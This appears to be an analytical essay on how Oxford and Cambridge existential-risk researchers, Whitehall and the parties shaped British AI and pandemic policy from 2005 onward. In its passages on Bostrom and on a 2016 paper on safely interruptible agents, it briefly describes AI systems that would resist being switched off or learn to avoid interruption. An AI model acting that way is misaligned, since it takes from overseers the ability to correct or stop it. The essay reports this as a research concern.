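# Why British policymakers took existential risk seriously: universities, the civil service and party politics

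## The question, and how British government works

From about 2012, British ministers, officials and parliamentarians began to treat pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as possible catastrophes for humanity, and this shift became much faster after 2020. As late as April 2018, after a nine-month inquiry, the Artificial Intelligence Committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Parliament, discussed superintelligence, meaning machines that far surpass human thinking, but set it aside. Its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), described the real risks of AI as "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". In November 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park whose programme included the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI.

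What happened in between is the puzzle, along with what did not happen afterwards, since Britain still has no law governing the development of the most powerful AI models. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, describe the British approach as less cautious than the European Union's but more willing to address risks than the American one. (The three write from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside an Oxford institute, so they belong to the network whose influence is partly in dispute.)

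### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential, such as a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a national or global scale that need not threaten human survival. Covid-19, for example, was a catastrophe but came nowhere near causing extinction. British officials more often use the term "catastrophic risk", which commits them to less, because they can plan for a pandemic with hundreds of thousands of deaths without having an opinion about extinction.

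Many of the researchers who took these subjects to Westminster also had ties to effective altruism, a movement that began largely in Oxford and tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Some of them were also longtermists, who believe that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists worry about extinction mainly because it would prevent all later generations from existing. But extinction would also kill everyone now alive, which most people would think reason enough to prevent it, so a politician can worry about superintelligence without accepting effective altruism or longtermism.

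In 2023, British officials adopted the phrase "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. "Loss of control" means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

### Attention, institutions and law

Whether Britain took existential risk seriously depends a good deal on what one counts. Attention is the easiest to give, through speeches, hearings, debates and answers to questions. Official institutions are harder to create because they need money, staff and someone to run them. Binding law is the hardest to pass because it puts duties on companies or ministers that a court can enforce.

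Politicians can pay attention to a risk without creating policies or institutions to address it. As prime minister in 2019, Boris Johnson asked the United Nations General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future", and Ritchie and colleagues note that no policy immediately followed. In a short debate on 8 January in the House of Lords (2026), the Conservative Lord Fairfax of Cameron called the advent of superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity". A few weeks earlier, a minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, had given the government's view in a written answer, the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). She said that superintelligence was a matter of considerable debate and uncertainty, but that the possibility of its development "must be taken seriously". She then pointed to an institution, the AI Security Institute.

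The institute (AISI) is the clearest British achievement at that second level. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. According to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, it was the first state-sponsored body anywhere to focus on the safety of advanced AI in the public interest, and its main job is to test new models before and after release.

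The government has done little to legislate on AI safety. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In October 2026 Rough reported that the government had introduced no such legislation. Ministers had gained a narrower power to make regulations on AI safety, aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content, but had not used it. An explanation that accounts for the institute may therefore not account for the lack of legislation.

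### Who decides what in Britain

The prime minister is normally the leader of whichever party has a majority in the House of Commons, the elected chamber of 650 MPs. British elections usually give one party more than half the seats. A government with a majority controls most of the Commons timetable and can generally pass the bills it wants. When no government bill appears, the first place to look for the reason is therefore among ministers. A governing party can also replace its prime minister without an election, as the Conservatives did four times between 2016 and 2022.

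The civil service works under the ministers and consists of permanent, politically neutral officials who serve whichever party governs. People call the ministries and central offices collectively Whitehall, after the London street. According to the Institute for Government, a London think tank, civil servants keep their posts "regardless of who heads" the department (*How can ministers bring external support into departments?*). This permanence gives an idea a chance of outlasting the person who introduced it, but it also means that a minister in a hurry may find officials unpersuaded.

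Ministers therefore also have special advisers, political appointees who give the party-political advice that a neutral official should not and who leave when their minister does. The role dates from 1964, according to the Institute for Government's *Special advisers*. John Major's government in the 1990s had between 34 and 38 special advisers at any one time. On 31 March 2026 there were 159, according to official figures reported in *Spad numbers rocket to all-time high under Starmer* (Dunton, 2026), compared with roughly half a million permanent civil servants. Their influence comes from working closely with the minister. One adviser who cares about pandemics can bring the subject to a minister's attention within days, but work on it may end when the adviser leaves unless permanent officials have taken it up.

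Parliament gives outsiders other ways to influence policy. A select committee is a group of MPs or peers from several parties that takes evidence and publishes reports; the government must reply but need not agree. Anyone may submit evidence, and many people do. The 2018 Lords committee on artificial intelligence received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses. Select committees prefer to agree where they can. The Lords committee's chairman, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones, later thanked his colleagues for "such a high degree of unanimity", in the debate recorded in the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018).

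Most members of the Lords hold their seats for life, and none of them faces voters. They can revise and delay bills, but the Commons nearly always wins a direct conflict. The Lords can offer time and, on some subjects, knowledge. Much of that knowledge comes from the crossbenchers, peers who belong to no party. In January 2026, peers debated an international moratorium on superintelligence. The crossbencher Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, used his four minutes to explain Google DeepMind's five-level scale of machine ability (House of Lords, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026), which few elected politicians would be likely to do.

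An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is an informal group of MPs and peers from several parties, with no formal powers. Outside organisations often supply its staff, which gives campaigners and academics a convenient way to gain influence in Parliament. Lord Clement-Jones, who led the committee that set superintelligence aside in 2018, has co-chaired the APPG on AI for nine years. In the same January 2026 debate, published in the House of Lords' *Superintelligent AI* (2026), he said he was "increasingly alarmed about our trajectory", particularly in defence, but remained optimistic about what AI could do.

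Finally, an MP or peer who is not a minister can introduce a private member's bill. The Commons sets aside only a few Fridays in each session for these bills, and they rarely become law without the government's help. Sponsors often know this and introduce a bill to get the issue debated. So a private member's bill on existential risk is usually evidence of attention to the subject, whatever the bill would require if it passed.

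"Cross-party", the British term, describes agreement across these bodies better than the American "bipartisan", because Britain has more than two parties that matter and some members of the Lords belong to none. The 2018 committee had a Liberal Democrat chair and included Conservatives, Labour peers, crossbenchers and the Bishop of Oxford. Agreement between parties also matters for different reasons in the two countries. In the United States, a president's party may lack the votes in Congress to pass a bill alone, so support from the other party can decide whether it becomes law. A British government with a majority can legislate without opposition votes, so cross-party support matters to it mainly later, when another party takes office and decides what to keep.

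### Three explanations

Researchers in the field tend to favour an explanation that starts with the universities. Oxford had the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from 2005 to 2024, and Cambridge has had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) since 2012. Both cities are about an hour by train from Westminster. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank on extreme risks, later brought similar ideas to officials. If these networks mattered most, politicians and departments that dealt with the researchers should have acted earlier than those that did not, and policies should contain recognisable traces of the researchers' proposals. Years of good access without any change in policy would count against this explanation, as would a sudden rise in concern among people the researchers had never met.

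Another explanation is the state's existing habit of planning for disasters. British officials planned for floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks long before anyone asked them about superintelligence, and they publish a version of their classified risk assessment as the National Risk Register. On this view, they added extreme risks to a list they already kept. If so, concern should appear in risk registers and exercises before it appears in speeches, and staff and budgets should remain after a sympathetic minister leaves. A programme that collapsed when one special adviser left would be evidence against this explanation.

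Party culture is another possible explanation. The British parties did not divide over existential risk as American parties have divided over many scientific questions, so no politician lost allies by taking it up. If this was decisive, policy should survive a change of government. That was tested in July 2024, when Labour replaced the Conservatives, who had governed for fourteen years.

The policy's survival through a change of government would not show that party culture was the reason, because a strong civil service could also have kept it going. If party culture was the reason, Labour should have supported the policy while still in opposition, when it had no officials to brief it day by day. Under the civil-service explanation, ministers might arrive indifferent and continue their predecessors' work anyway. The university and civil-service explanations also overlap, since a department's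 hiring of a researcher from Oxford is evidence for both.

### The rivals

At least five other explanations compete with these, and some of them need neither universities nor officials.

| Explanation | What should have happened if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The shock of ChatGPT | Little movement on AI before the end of 2022 and a great deal after; similar reactions in other rich countries | Serious official work on advanced AI before that date |
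| Lobbying by AI companies | Policy follows what the leading companies want at the time, including where they resist | Ministers impose costs that the companies opposed |
| The search for a role after Brexit | A taste for summits, declarations and anything else that lets Britain convene others | Expensive domestic work that no foreign audience sees |
| One prime minister's interest | Policy rises with Sunak and fades once he leaves office in 2024 | Institutions start before him or grow after him |
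| Covid-19 | Concern grows from 2020, with biological risks first and AI behind | Interest in AI grows while pandemic preparedness slips |

There is more evidence for the Brexit explanation than it may seem. In 2021 the technology secretary, Oliver Dowden, wrote that leaving the European Union gave Britain "a fresh opportunity to set the global path for digital regulation", a line that Ritchie and colleagues quote. In 2018 the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee had already urged the government to convene a global summit on AI norms, in the same report that set superintelligence aside. The wish to host a summit therefore existed among people who did not think extinction worth much of their time. Britain's decision to hold the 2023 summit may need less explanation than its choice of subject, which still has to be explained.

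Dates cannot distinguish between all of these explanations. Sunak became prime minister on 25 October 2022 and the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so anything that began in 2023 fits both explanations. The lobbying explanation has a different weakness. Companies may want to avoid rules, or they may want rules that only large companies can afford to meet, so lobbying can seem to explain either outcome. Testing the explanation requires knowing what a given company asked for, and when.

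### Two ideas from political science

Several of these explanations could be true together, and the American political scientist John Kingdon offered a way to combine them. His 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* describes how ideas circulate among specialists for years before anyone acts on them, though most of the ideas fade. The specialists try them out on others "by going to lunch, circulating papers, publishing articles, holding hearings", in a passage reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*. Kingdon called this process "softening up".

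The rest of the theory concerns timing. Kingdon distinguished three streams that run largely independently: the problems competing for politicians' attention, the proposals specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning who holds power and what they want. Occasionally the streams meet and open a policy window, a short period in which policy can change. These windows favour people Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand", as quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*. They need a proposal ready because attention usually moves on before anyone can write one.

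Applied to Britain, Kingdon's scheme combines some of the rival explanations into one. Covid-19 or ChatGPT could supply the problem, Oxford and Cambridge the proposal, and a prime minister looking for a role the politics. This combination is attractive, but a little too easy to make. Political scientists often use the scheme, and in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022. They also report a standing complaint that such studies lack rigour and define their main concepts inconsistently. Once a policy has changed, anyone can look back and find a window, so the explanation is informative only if written, dated proposals existed before the window opened. It also helps to examine windows in which nothing changed.

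Peter Haas, another American political scientist, focused on the specialists themselves. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special journal issue on experts and international policy, Haas (1992) used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes a problem and what would relieve it, standards for judging what counts as knowledge, and a set of practices aimed at the problem, presumably because they think those practices will improve human welfare.

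Haas argues that experts gain influence when politicians face a technical problem whose consequences they can only partly estimate. The politicians do not know what their own interests are, so they turn to experts to interpret the problem for them. If the experts then gain posts and power inside the administration, their influence becomes part of the institution and can persist. To show that experts made the difference, Haas and his fellow contributors compared policymakers in one country over time, and compared countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not.

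Existential-risk researchers fit parts of this definition better than others. They share values and a project, but common standards of knowledge are harder to find in a field that mixes philosophers, biologists and computer scientists and studies events that have never happened. Government also listened to other experts. In 2017, while the Lords committee was taking evidence, other AI researchers told it that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from more immediate problems. The committee's report came much closer to their diagnosis than to that of the existential-risk researchers. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that scholars had developed Haas's theory little in two decades and had applied it mostly to groups of scientists. A network of officials could also count as an epistemic community, which is a real possibility in Whitehall.

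Haas also noted a limit on experts' influence. In his special issue, G. John Ikenberry studied the economists who helped design the economic settlement after the Second World War, and concluded that experts' agreement could shape policy only in areas away from the "political whirl". If that holds for Britain, the university explanation depends on the party explanation, since the researchers could get a hearing because the parties had not yet begun to fight over their subject.

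## Oxford and Cambridge researchers gain access to Westminster, 2005 to 2018

### Two centres and who paid for them

In 2005 James Martin, a British computing entrepreneur, gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest donation in the university's history. A small part of the money, enough for a few salaries for three years, allowed the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom to found the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) retells an institute legend in which the university seated Bostrom beside Martin at a dinner and Bostrom explained existential risk to him, though Bostrom remembers no single turning point.

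Anders Sandberg, one of FHI's first recruits, writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that Martin's school at Oxford supplied about 60% of the institute's income up to 2016, and that the insurer Amlin and private donors each supplied about 20%. In its first years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They worked on an EU-funded project about the ethics of enhancing human abilities, and Sandberg admits that they sometimes took on less relevant subjects to pay the bills.

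Much larger sums arrived after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. FHI's staff grew to around 40. None of the large grants that Sandberg lists came from a British ministry, so the researchers could choose their own subjects without having to persuade officials that those subjects deserved public money.

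Cambridge followed with CSER in November 2012. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk: Building a Field and Influencing Policy* names three founders: the philosopher Huw Price, the Astronomer Royal Martin Rees, and Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became CSER's first executive director. Sandberg remembers him as "the only person known to be able to work on the Oxford-Cambridge bus". Tallinn provided early funding, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation later became a major funder.

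### What the researchers argued

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* argues that preventing extinction should come first. It starts from the utilitarian premise that a future with more happy lives is better. A civilisation spread across many galaxies could support an enormous number of lives for billions of years, so every year of delay in getting there loses some of them. But a delay of ten million years loses at most 1% of a future that lasts a billion years or more, while extinction loses all of it. On this reckoning, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. People who think we owe nothing to those who may never exist can reject the premise.

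The argument about AI starts from the possibility that machines will one day exceed human ability in almost every field. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that a system's ability and its goals are independent, so a very capable machine need not be kind. He also argued that many different goals would give a machine similar reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. A machine could therefore be dangerous without malice if it competently pursued a badly chosen goal. In his best-known example, a system told to improve a paperclip factory turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories.

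Eric Drexler, an engineer at FHI, objected in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people would often have little need for a single machine with goals of its own. Companies could instead build many narrower AI services and get much of the benefit with less of the risk. Much of the risk therefore depends on whether developers build systems that act independently towards goals, and in the 2010s nobody could show a parliamentary committee whether they would.

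FHI's researchers worried that advances in biotechnology would let far more people make pathogens dangerous enough to cause a pandemic. They also recognised that publishing a detailed warning could teach an attacker what to do. One response they studied was improving methods for tracing an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it.

They had a more general reason to worry about technology. Our species has existed for roughly 200,000 years. If natural hazards had carried even a one in 14,000 chance of extinction each year, our chance of surviving that long would have been below one in a million. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall published a careful version of this argument in 2019, allowing for the fact that only a species that has survived can make the calculation. The argument limits how high the risk from asteroids and volcanoes could be, but not the risk from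 engineered viruses or AI, which have almost no track record.

CSER studied a wider range of risks, including environmental damage and climate change as well as AI and biology. Its philosophers argued that derailing civilisation would harm future generations, who have no vote and no one to speak for them. Where data were lacking, its researchers questioned experts using structured methods meant to limit individual bias. Such methods can make guesses about unprecedented events more rigorous, but they cannot test whether those guesses are right.

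### Effective altruism and DeepMind

Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, first became known for his work on poverty. He found that health programmes in poor countries differed in cost-effectiveness by many orders of magnitude, so a careless donor could lose 99% of the good their money might have done. In 2009 he met Will MacAskill, a graduate student, in what Ough treats as a crucial moment in the growth of effective altruism. Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members give a tenth of their income to charities they judge effective.

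Some effective altruists, comparing causes in the same way, shifted their focus from malaria to human extinction once they accepted Bostrom's estimate of what was at stake. The movement then gave FHI money and recruits. By October 2020 Open Philanthropy had committed about $115 million to projects on the risks of advanced AI, and its staff had cited Bostrom's work to explain why.

DeepMind, the London AI company, was part of the same circle almost from its foundation in 2010. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at FHI's first conference on AI, in January 2011, and Tallinn was an early investor. Bostrom gave a talk at the company in September 2014, after Google had bought it. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind published a joint paper on machines that people can safely interrupt. A system that learns from rewards may learn to avoid interruptions if they reduce its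 rewards, and the paper described training methods that remove this incentive. These ties make it harder to separate the influence of universities from that of companies. Hassabis had known the argument about existential risk for more than a decade when he discussed AI with the prime minister in 2023.

Sociologists would recognise this circle as a community with its own ways of recruiting members and deciding what to believe. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They begin with an imagined American student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job at an AI company. They argue that these activities both recruit people and produce the field's evidence, so its moral convictions and claims to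 knowledge reinforce each other.

That is relevant to Haas's test, which requires an epistemic community to share standards of knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues think this community does, although its standards are not those of any university discipline. A smaller British example is FHI's Research Scholars Programme, which from 2018 paid promising young people to spend two years at the institute. But the study describes a community that had grown large by 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding it heavily, and we cannot tell from it how much the community influenced any particular British decision.

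A later reply, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), largely accepts Ahmed and colleagues' diagnosis, including the field's reliance on trust and reputation and the large political influence of a fairly small group, but criticises them for setting no minimum standards for research. It proposes that researchers share their materials publicly and disclose what they find when they deliberately try to break a system, so that outsiders can check their claims. This would help outsiders check experiments on existing models more than it would help them check the forecasts that politicians heard in the 2010s, which concerned machines nobody had built. The news site Transformer made the related point in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that researchers who built their own institutions had escaped some of academia's burdens and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

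### Ways into government

Rees was already in Parliament, where he had sat as a crossbench peer since 2005. He could speak in debates and ask questions that ministers had to answer. He was also president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, from 2005 to 2010. In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, he gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. An Oxford philosopher in his thirties who said the same things would have had a harder time being taken seriously.

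Such standing has limits, though. Rees was not a member of the committee on AI that the Lords appointed in June 2017. The Royal Society did not fully share his worries. Ritchie and colleagues report that it concluded in April 2017 that overarching regulation of machine learning would be inappropriate.

According to a short notice from the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom visited 10 Downing Street, the prime minister's office, on 12 November 2013 and gave advice on existential risk and on how to make institutions work better, among other subjects. He may not have met the prime minister, then David Cameron, since many advisers and officials work in the building. The visit is hard to connect with any later policy, but it shows that someone at Number 10 was willing to hear about existential risk nine years before ChatGPT and with no pandemic under way.

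The government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, devoted his 2014 annual report to innovation and risk. The accompanying evidence included a short paper by Ord and his FHI colleague Nick Beckstead on managing existential risk from new technologies. The paper is the kind of proposal that Kingdon's theory requires, officially published on a known date long before anyone had a reason to act on it.

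Workshops drew less attention and probably reached more officials. By about 2020 CSER had held over 35 of them for academics, technologists, think tanks and government representatives. In November 2018 its researcher Shahar Avin attended a conference on deterrence at Ditchley Park, a country house that hosts private policy discussions, and the centre was also represented at a meeting on severe biological threats at Wilton Park, a Foreign Office agency. CSER later ran a series on propaganda and machine learning with the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Officials who attended such events could learn the vocabulary and find out whom to call, but the events leave few public records, so the number who did is unknown.

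One possible explanation for this access is the universities' hold on British public life. *Elitist Britain* (2019), a report by the government's Social Mobility Commission and the Sutton Trust, a social mobility charity, found that fewer than 1% of the population had attended Oxford or Cambridge. The share was 24% among MPs, 38% among members of the Lords, 57% in the cabinet and 56% among permanent secretaries, the officials who run ministries.

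An Oxford researcher who wants a meeting will therefore often share a university with the person who arranges it, which may help with the first email. But the figures cannot show that anyone used the connection, or that a minister believed what the researcher said. FHI is unlikely to have taught these people, because it opened in 2005 and its staff were not required to teach. Graduates of the two universities had also dominated British government for generations without taking any interest in extinction, so their dominance cannot explain why that interest began, although it may help to explain why the idea spread faster once it existed.

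### Why universities claim influence

Universities had money at stake too. Every six or seven years, expert panels grade research at British universities in the Research Excellence Framework (REF), and public funding bodies use the grades to distribute roughly £2 billion a year. Since 2014, part of the grade has depended on "impact", meaning effects outside academia such as changes to public policy. Impact counted for 20% of the grade in 2014 and 25% in 2021.

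Departments describe their impact in case studies, with about 750 words for the details and a list of supporting evidence. The rules reward researchers for giving evidence to select committees, and universities for tracing recommendations back to that evidence. They give no credit for reporting that a committee heard the evidence but didn't follow it. This makes a case study more a promotional document than a history. Both centres' philosophy departments submitted one in 2021.

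Some of the evidence is thin. The University of Oxford's *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance* cites viewing figures, celebrity endorsements and readers' comments on social media to show that *Superintelligence* changed public opinion. Half of the twelve items in Cambridge's list are testimonials, several from people who had worked with CSER. The two universities also cited some of the same successes, including *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report with 26 authors from several institutions. Cambridge also credited CSER with inspiring Finland's government to commission a report on existential risk. Sandberg, however, traces that report to a workshop that the Finnish foreign ministry held with the Global Priorities Project, a joint venture of FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism.

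FHI had reasons beyond the REF to seek influence. Sandberg says the Oxford Martin School had always pressed its institutes to answer the "so what?" question, and FHI's staff believed that humanity's survival might depend on their being heard. Despite FHI's good impact story, the Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020, the last year that Oxford's case study covers. Staff blamed rigid bureaucracy; Ough also heard that the institute neglected the faculty and thought itself above routine rules. FHI's reputation suffered further when Bankman-Fried's business collapsed in 2022 and when Bostrom apologised in January 2023 for a racist email he had written in 1996. Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024.

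### The Commons inquiry of 2016

Oxford's most substantial policy claim concerns the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which opened an inquiry into robotics and AI in March 2016. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at FHI, gave oral evidence on 24 May (the case study gives the date as 24 March). He appeared alongside Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons. Committee members had already brought up the *Terminator* films with the previous witnesses, and the chair had asked to draw the discussion "back from the apocalyptic abyss".

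In the transcript published by the Science and Technology Committee, Cotton-Barratt said that AI researchers surveyed saw perhaps a 10% chance of human-level AI in the 2020s and an even chance by some date between 2040 and 2050. He said it could be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity, or something in the middle, so it deserved attention decades ahead. When the chair asked what legislators should do, he said it was too early to answer many of the long-term questions definitively and that "as legislators you should not be trying to create one". He added that any rules they made for current systems should still make sense if the systems became far more capable.

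FHI's witness wanted more research into how machines reach decisions and how to align their actions with human interests. He had not asked for a law against dangerous AI, so a decision by the committee not to propose one would not show that the researchers lacked influence.

FHI, CSER, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that Tallinn had helped to found, sent the committee joint written evidence calling for a "Warnock-Style" commission. The philosopher Mary Warnock had chaired an inquiry into fertility treatment in the 1980s that led to a law and a regulator. The model was a shrewd choice because it gave MPs a British precedent for handling an unsettling technology before it became common.

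In October the Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2016) and recommended a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute. Oxford's case study credits Cotton-Barratt's testimony with informing this recommendation, and some evidence supports this. The committee cited the joint proposal and named both centres as proof of Britain's strength. Cotton-Barratt had told MPs that Britain was "world-leading" in studying these questions and had "the intellectual leadership". The committee concluded that Britain was "world-leading" in considering the implications of AI and could provide "global intellectual leadership".

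The committee might well have recommended something similar without FHI, because other groups also proposed a commission. Nesta, a foundation that promotes innovation, had published a proposal for a "Machine Intelligence Commission" in February 2016, before the inquiry began, and the committee cited that too. Another group, Future Advocacy, also asked for a Warnock-style body.

The proposed commission would also have had a different focus from FHI's. The committee said the issues needing attention were whether systems work as intended, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety. It quoted Cotton-Barratt on Go, medical data and making machine decisions easier to understand. It came closest to his institute's main concern in a paragraph on DeepMind's work with Oxford academics on a "kill switch", which would let people interrupt an AI system safely. That paragraph also mentioned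 a new paper on AI safety problems by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two American universities. The recommendation went no further than asking the commission to advise on any regulation needed to set "limits to [AI's] progression". The committee judged it too soon for sector-wide rules. In the press notice, *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), the interim chair, Tania Mathias, said that AI machines still had "narrow and specific roles".

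The government replied to the committee in January 2017. In a statement published by the British Academy (2017), two academics leading a project on data governance welcomed the news that ministers would draw on expert advice about principles and regulation. The government did not set up a standing commission at the Turing Institute, but in 2018 it created a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to encourage responsible uses of AI. This remit fitted the committee's list of issues better than Bostrom's.

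### The Lords inquiry of 2017 and 2018

The Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence gave Bostrom a prominent place. Its *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* records that on 10 October 2017 he answered the opening questions alongside two computer scientists, Wendy Hall of Southampton and Michael Wooldridge, the head of Oxford's computer science department. Wooldridge was much less worried about superintelligence than Bostrom, so the committee heard two very different views from the same university.

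Oxford's case study links Bostrom's testimony and FHI's written evidence to two of the committee's recommendations. One was to expand funding for doctoral places in AI, but Hall is a likelier source for that. Five days after the hearing, the government published a review of the AI industry by Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, which called for at least 200 new doctoral places. The Lords asked for the number to be "further expanded". More doctoral students might help with safety research, but they would also speed up development of the technology that worried Bostrom.

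The other recommendation was that funders should require AI researchers to show awareness of how others might misuse their work. The link to the researchers is easier to believe here. FHI and CSER had held a workshop on misuse in 2017, and the resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in February 2018, just in time for the committee to cite it in a footnote. It covered what hackers, propagandists and attackers with drones could do with AI, none of which requires a machine to escape human control. The researchers seem to have influenced the committee most where their concerns overlapped with ordinary security policy.

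A third claim is weaker still, because it rests on a point that dozens of witnesses could have made. In October 2017 the APPG on AI quoted Allan Dafoe, who led FHI's work on AI governance, saying that AI was both a national and an international issue. The group then recommended looking at AI through both "a national and international lens".

Cambridge's main claim to influence in Britain was that CSER's researchers had worked with MPs and peers to create a new APPG for Future Generations, separately from these inquiries. The only evidence it could cite of influence on the Lords report was the footnote.

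The Lords' report of April 2018 dealt mostly with biased algorithms, data protection and the market power of a few technology companies. The Lords considered existing regulation sufficient and suggested a voluntary code under which companies would tell people when AI was making significant decisions about them. They had heard Bostrom at the start of their inquiry but still judged the real risks "far more mundane". Both Houses of Parliament had heard the researchers since Bostrom's visit to Downing Street in November 2013, but this access had not led to a law or an official body to deal with the danger that worried them most.

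## A cross-party parliamentary group for future generations, 2017 to 2021

Cambridge's claim that CSER helped to create an APPG for Future Generations is easier to check than most claims of academic influence. The founders wrote down their aims before the group existed, and its staff later published their costs, their targets and their estimates of how much credit they deserved. Parliament's records cover some of the same events.

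### The students' paper

The group began as a student research project. In 2016 CSER supported the creation of the Cambridge Future of Sentience Society, and three people from the society compared how other countries represent people who are not yet born. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan wrote a paper before the group existed, and a later edition, *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (2024), starts from the premises that governments concentrate on the short term and that society thinks the interests of future people matter. They assume the second premise without trying to prove it, and acknowledge the old philosophical puzzle that our choices help determine which people will exist.

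Jones and colleagues then make an economic argument. A country that reduces the risk of a global catastrophe pays the whole cost, while the benefits go to the whole world and to later generations, who have no vote. Each government therefore has reason to do too little. They then look at six institutions meant to correct this.

| Country | Institution | Years | Powers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
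| Finland | Committee for the Future | From 1993 | Advice, from a permanent committee of 17 MPs | The longest-lived of the six |
| Israel | Commission for Future Generations | 2001 to 2006 | Could propose bills and, in effect, veto them | Nobody replaced the first commissioner |
| Scotland | Future Forum | From 2005 | Research and public debate | Survived, with an influence that is hard to measure |
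| Hungary | Commissioner for Future Generations | 2008 to 2012 | Investigated complaints and went to court | A new constitution merged the post with others and cut its powers |
| Singapore | Centre for Strategic Futures | From 2009 | Advice, from inside the prime minister's office | Secure under a party that had governed for half a century |
| Wales | Future Generations Commissioner | From 2016 | Recommendations that public bodies have a duty to follow | Too new to judge |

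Jones and colleagues concluded that politicians tend to reject an institution that gets too much power too early. Members of Israel's parliament had complained that the commission had "too much authority to interfere in their work". But an institution with no power is little use to future generations, and the paper does not resolve this dilemma.

The evidence for the pattern is thin because it comes mainly from two countries. Israel also gave cost as a reason, and Hungary's commissioner lost power in a constitutional overhaul that merged four such posts.

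A further difficulty in Britain was that no Parliament can bind its successors. A government had easily abolished the Sustainable Development Commission, an official adviser and critic, in 2010. Jones and colleagues therefore proposed starting with an APPG, which needed only ten interested parliamentarians. This was to be followed by a joint committee of MPs and peers that would check every government bill for its effects on future generations, as an existing committee does for human rights. They also thought any new institution should have an explicit duty to consider existential risks from technology, since only Israel's institution had come close to having one. They rejected the philosopher Rupert Read's idea of a third chamber of randomly chosen citizens with a veto over laws, because institutions with vetoes had not lasted.

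### How the group worked

The group registered in October 2017. CSER provided its secretariat, which students ran at first, with Natalie Jones and Tildy Stokes as coordinators. Daniel Zeichner, the Labour MP for Cambridge, was the first chair, and the other officers were Rees, the Labour MP Bambos Charalambous and the Conservative MP Cheryl Gillan. Charalambous later took over as chair. His co-chair was the crossbencher Lord Bird, who had co-founded *The Big Issue*, a magazine sold by homeless people.

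At the launch in January 2018, two speakers doubted that a group like this could achieve much. Angus Hanton, a campaigner for fairness between generations who was in the audience, reported their remarks in *New APPG launched to fight for Future Generations*. Rees said that change was unlikely to start with politicians and would need a large public movement, like the one for racial equality. David Runciman, a Cambridge professor of politics, thought a search for consensus would fail because the most important decisions are always contentious, but the group still looked for consensus.

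On 19 July 2018, three months after the Lords committee's report on AI, the group held an event on AI safety in the House of Commons, and CSER published a summary. Edward Felten, who had advised President Obama's White House on technology, expected AI to remain a set of narrow tools. He worried more about people using machines to attack one another than about machines attacking people. Bostrom disagreed. He said there was a very real chance of general AI within a few decades, and that far too little work was being done on keeping it under control.

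Shahar Avin of CSER thought governments would struggle to regulate algorithms, because ideas spread, but would find it easier to regulate the computing hardware that algorithms need. The series was also due to cover biotechnology, environmental resources and nuclear risks.

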